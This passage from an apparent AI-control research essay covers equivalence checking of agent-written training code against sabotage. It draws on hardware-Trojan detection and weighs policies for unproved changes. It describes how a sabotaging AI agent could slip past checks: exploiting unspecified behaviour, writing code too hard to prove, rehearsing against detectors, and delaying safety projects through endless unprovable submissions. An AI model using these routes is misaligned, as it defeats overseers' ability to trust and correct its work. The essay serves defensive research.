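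One reply to the objection is that reviewers may be worse at checking logic in numerical code than in ordinary research code. Dirigo's 600 faulty kernels had all passed a standard test, but this shows an advantage only over testing, not over review, since nobody asked a current AI model to find the same faults. The 76 previously unknown bugs that Vu and Tan found are better evidence, because they were in established projects where people had presumably read much of the code. Those bugs were accidental, so we can only infer that reviewers would also miss deliberate ones. That inference seems fairly safe for kernels, where a fault can depend on the order in which thousands of threads run, but less safe for a short loss function.

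A second reply is that certificates free reviewers to spend more time on design. They do, but the time saved may be modest. If 31% of commits were pure refactorings, which is probably too high, and a checker could prove 24% of them equivalent, it would certify about 7% of all commits. The share of code certified could be larger, because optimizations are often long and splitting mixed commits would let a checker handle the long part.

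More time may not help much either. In Shenoy and colleagues' study, the auditors' AUROC was 0.51 after 30 minutes, 0.56 after an hour and 0.59 after 90 minutes, and the improvement could be chance. Extra auditors helped more. On a scale that gives half credit for a partial diagnosis, one human audit scored 21.9% on average, and the best diagnoses from two audits scored 33.9%. Pooling all three to six audits of each project raised this to 47%. These pooled scores assume that someone can tell the right diagnoses from the wrong ones. A company would probably gain more by using the time it saves for a second independent review than by making the first one longer.

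Proofs could also push saboteurs towards methods whose effects are harder to control. To reverse an experiment's conclusion through a design choice, a saboteur usually has to predict what the honest experiment would find and how the choice would change that result. Before six of the ten experiments, Shenoy and colleagues asked researchers to predict the results, and only about 40% of the predictions were fully correct. AI models did about as well. But a saboteur doesn't need an accurate prediction to adjust as results come in, or to just do the work badly.

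The objection therefore holds for research as a whole, where most of the danger is in design. It is weaker for kernels and code that divides training among GPUs, where the design is often settled and a small logic error can affect an entire run.

### What happened with hardware Trojans

Chip designers have dealt with a similar threat for longer. A hardware Trojan is a malicious circuit hidden in a chip's design. Designers often send a finished design to another company, which might translate it into logic gates or reduce its power use. The returned version should behave the same as the original, and designers check this by comparing it with a trusted "golden" model, which corresponds to the reference program here.

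Farahmandi, Huang and Mishra, in *Trojan Localization using Symbolic Algebra*, turn both circuits into polynomials. If x and y are bits, "x and y" is x · y and "not x" is 1 − x. Suppose the golden model computes "x or y", which is x + y − x · y, and the returned circuit computes "not (not x and not y)". The second expands to

1 − (1 − x) · (1 − y) = x + y − x · y

so the two match. Any difference that remains after expansion points to the part of the circuit that somebody changed.

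The method found the Trojans in all seven benchmark circuits. In the largest, which had about 70,000 gates, it took 39 seconds and flagged 22 gates, including all five that belonged to the Trojan. A commercial equivalence checker missed that Trojan. Farahmandi and colleagues attribute the miss partly to the tool's use of random test patterns to pair up parts of the two designs. A Trojan that those patterns don't activate can make the wrong parts look the same. Checkers for training code also have to pair up parts of two programs, so the pairing needs the same protection as the proof.

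These results apply to Trojans that change specified behaviour. *Verification Techniques for Hardware Security* (Fern, 2016) describes two other classes. The first leaks information through physical effects, such as power use, without changing what the circuit computes. The second changes only behaviour that the specification leaves open, such as a memory buffer's output between reads if the specification defines that output only during a read. Fern notes that even a perfect equivalence checker would miss the second class, because the altered chip still does everything the golden model requires.

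Designers could prevent this by specifying every value, but that can make the hardware larger. In one processor, replacing every unspecified value in the control unit with zero made that unit almost 8% larger. Fern's alternative is to fix only the unspecified values that have an effect an outsider could observe. To find them, a checker compares two copies of the design that differ only in an unspecified value and looks for any such effect. This is a test of noninterference, and it could work for training code too. For example, a checker could test whether the contents of unused padding in a batch can affect the gradient.

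Dai and Yavuz (2021), in *A Symbolic Approach to Detecting Hardware Trojans Triggered by Don't Care Transitions*, add that tools that turn a design into gates can create new open choices, so they look for these choices in the translated circuit rather than the original description. The equivalent for kernels would be to check the compiled code, which few checkers for training code do.

Detectors that don't use a golden model have been less successful. Behnam (2018), in *Validation of Hardware Security and Trust*, describes several that look for suspicious features, such as circuits that never affect the output during testing. Other researchers designed Trojans to evade one detector, and when a new detector appeared, someone designed a Trojan to evade that too. Behnam also points out that an attacker can run one of these detectors, FANCI, on their own Trojan in advance, because FANCI's result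 doesn't depend on secret test inputs.

Rehearsing an attack helps much less against a sound equivalence check, because practice cannot make two different functions equal. It can still help an author find what the formal model ignores or the specification leaves open. The attackers in this literature are mostly researchers testing a defence, so the results are better evidence of what is possible than of how often real saboteurs try it.

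Many chip buyers have no golden model because they buy the design from the company they distrust. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025) lists this among the main limits of formal methods, along with the work of writing specifications and the cost of proofs for large circuits. In *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators*, Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues (2023) avoid the need for a golden model by comparing a design with itself. Their checker allows two copies of the design to have any histories, then gives both the same inputs. If the copies can still behave differently, earlier events affect current behaviour, as happens when a Trojan waits for a particular sequence of events.

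The method found every Trojan that waits in this way in a public collection of accelerators, chips built for one kind of computation. It works only for designs whose results should depend only on the current input. A scoring function written as a pure function has that property, so a similar check could show that its scores don't depend on how often it has run, though this application is an inference.

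Somebody also has to confirm that the factory built the approved design. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) describes how researchers compared electron microscope images of chips with design files they had altered in 40 places. They found 37 of the changes and missed three on the chip with the smallest features. This check is much easier for software, because it means comparing the hashes of two files rather than photographing a chip.

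Layout defences, which are meant to leave no room on a chip for a Trojan, have also had mixed results. In the contest described in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, 23 chip designers in four teams defended layouts against three expert attackers. Even the highly optimized layouts still had some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit.

Unlike most chip buyers, a company that trains AI models usually has the old version of any code an agent rewrites, and can use it as the golden model. When an agent writes a new feature, the company has no golden model to compare it with.

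### False alarms and unknown verdicts

If AI agents submitted 1,000 kernels a day and the checker performed as Dirigo did on its collection of AI-written programs, it would prove about 240 correct and find real faults in 86. The other 674 would remain undecided, including about 32 for which the solver reports a difference that nobody can reproduce. Reviewing each undecided kernel for 20 minutes would take 225 hours, or 28 people working eight hours each. LARK proved a much larger share of the kernels it tried, so better tools should reduce this workload, but they would need far more computation per kernel.

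False alarms usually take less work to resolve than unknown verdicts, because a machine can replay a reported counterexample, often within seconds, while an unknown verdict comes with no counterexample to replay. Alive2's results suggest that more computing time may not resolve an unknown verdict.

Methods that look for suspicious code or behaviour have a bigger problem with false alarms. According to Farahmandi and colleagues, FANCI flags 1% to 8% of a circuit's nodes, and flags some even in circuits without a Trojan. At one threshold, Shenoy and colleagues' human auditors flagged 51% of the sabotaged projects and 31% of the honest ones. If 10 projects in 1,000 were sabotaged, auditors with those rates would flag about 5 of them and about 307 of the 990 honest ones, so only 1.6% of the flagged projects would be sabotaged.

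Actual sabotage may be even rarer. Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) found that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of simulated runs, and overeagerness explained many of those cases. The rate tended to fall close to zero when the settings were more realistic and didn't nudge the models to misbehave. If sabotage is that rare, a detector with a false alarm rate of even a few percent would mostly flag honest work.

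An equivalence checker avoids much of this difficulty because using it doesn't require judging intent. The company should reject a kernel that gives the wrong answer, whether the fault is sabotage or a mistake. Accidental bugs also produce counterexamples, so a confirmed counterexample is a good reason to block a change but only weak evidence that its author intended sabotage.

### What to do with unproved changes

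A company needs a rule for undecided changes before the first one arrives, because otherwise people will probably approve them when a deadline is close. The options below, and their effects on a hostile author, are inferences from how checkers behave.

| Policy | Cost to honest work | What a saboteur could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the change if it passes ordinary tests | Very little | A way around the proof, by writing code that is too hard for the checker |
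| Reject it and keep the last certified version | Lost speed or features | Delay |
| Ask the agent for a version that is easier to prove | More computation, perhaps slower code | More chances to find a flaw in the checker |
| Ask a person to review it | Reviewers' time | Whatever reviewers miss |
| Run it alongside the certified version and compare | The cost of running both | Differences within the tolerance |
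| Allow it only in small experiments | No benefit to the main run | Misleading experimental results |

Rejection is the safest policy, and how much it slows the code depends on what the company falls back on. For compilers, D'Silva and colleagues cite a roughly fivefold slowdown for the extreme option of turning off every optimization and making the compiled code follow the source step by step. Keeping the last certified version usually causes a much smaller slowdown.

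If the company sends changes back for another try, it should limit the number of attempts and record them. An author who keeps submitting code that is wrong only on very unusual inputs deserves a closer look, even though an honest author could do the same.

The best policy also depends on where the code will run. For a kernel in a large training run, rejecting unproven code is reasonable because a certified version already exists and a fault could waste months of work. For scoring code, running both versions takes little extra compute. Exploratory scripts change too often for either policy, and most of them never affect a released model. A company could let agents run these scripts without proofs, as long as the scripts can't reach the main training run and someone repeats the experiment with certified code before anyone bases an important decision on the results.

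Even if strict rejection blocked every risky change, an agent could still delay a safety project. It could keep submitting improvements that the checker can't prove or disprove equivalent to the original code, and each rejection would look like bad luck.
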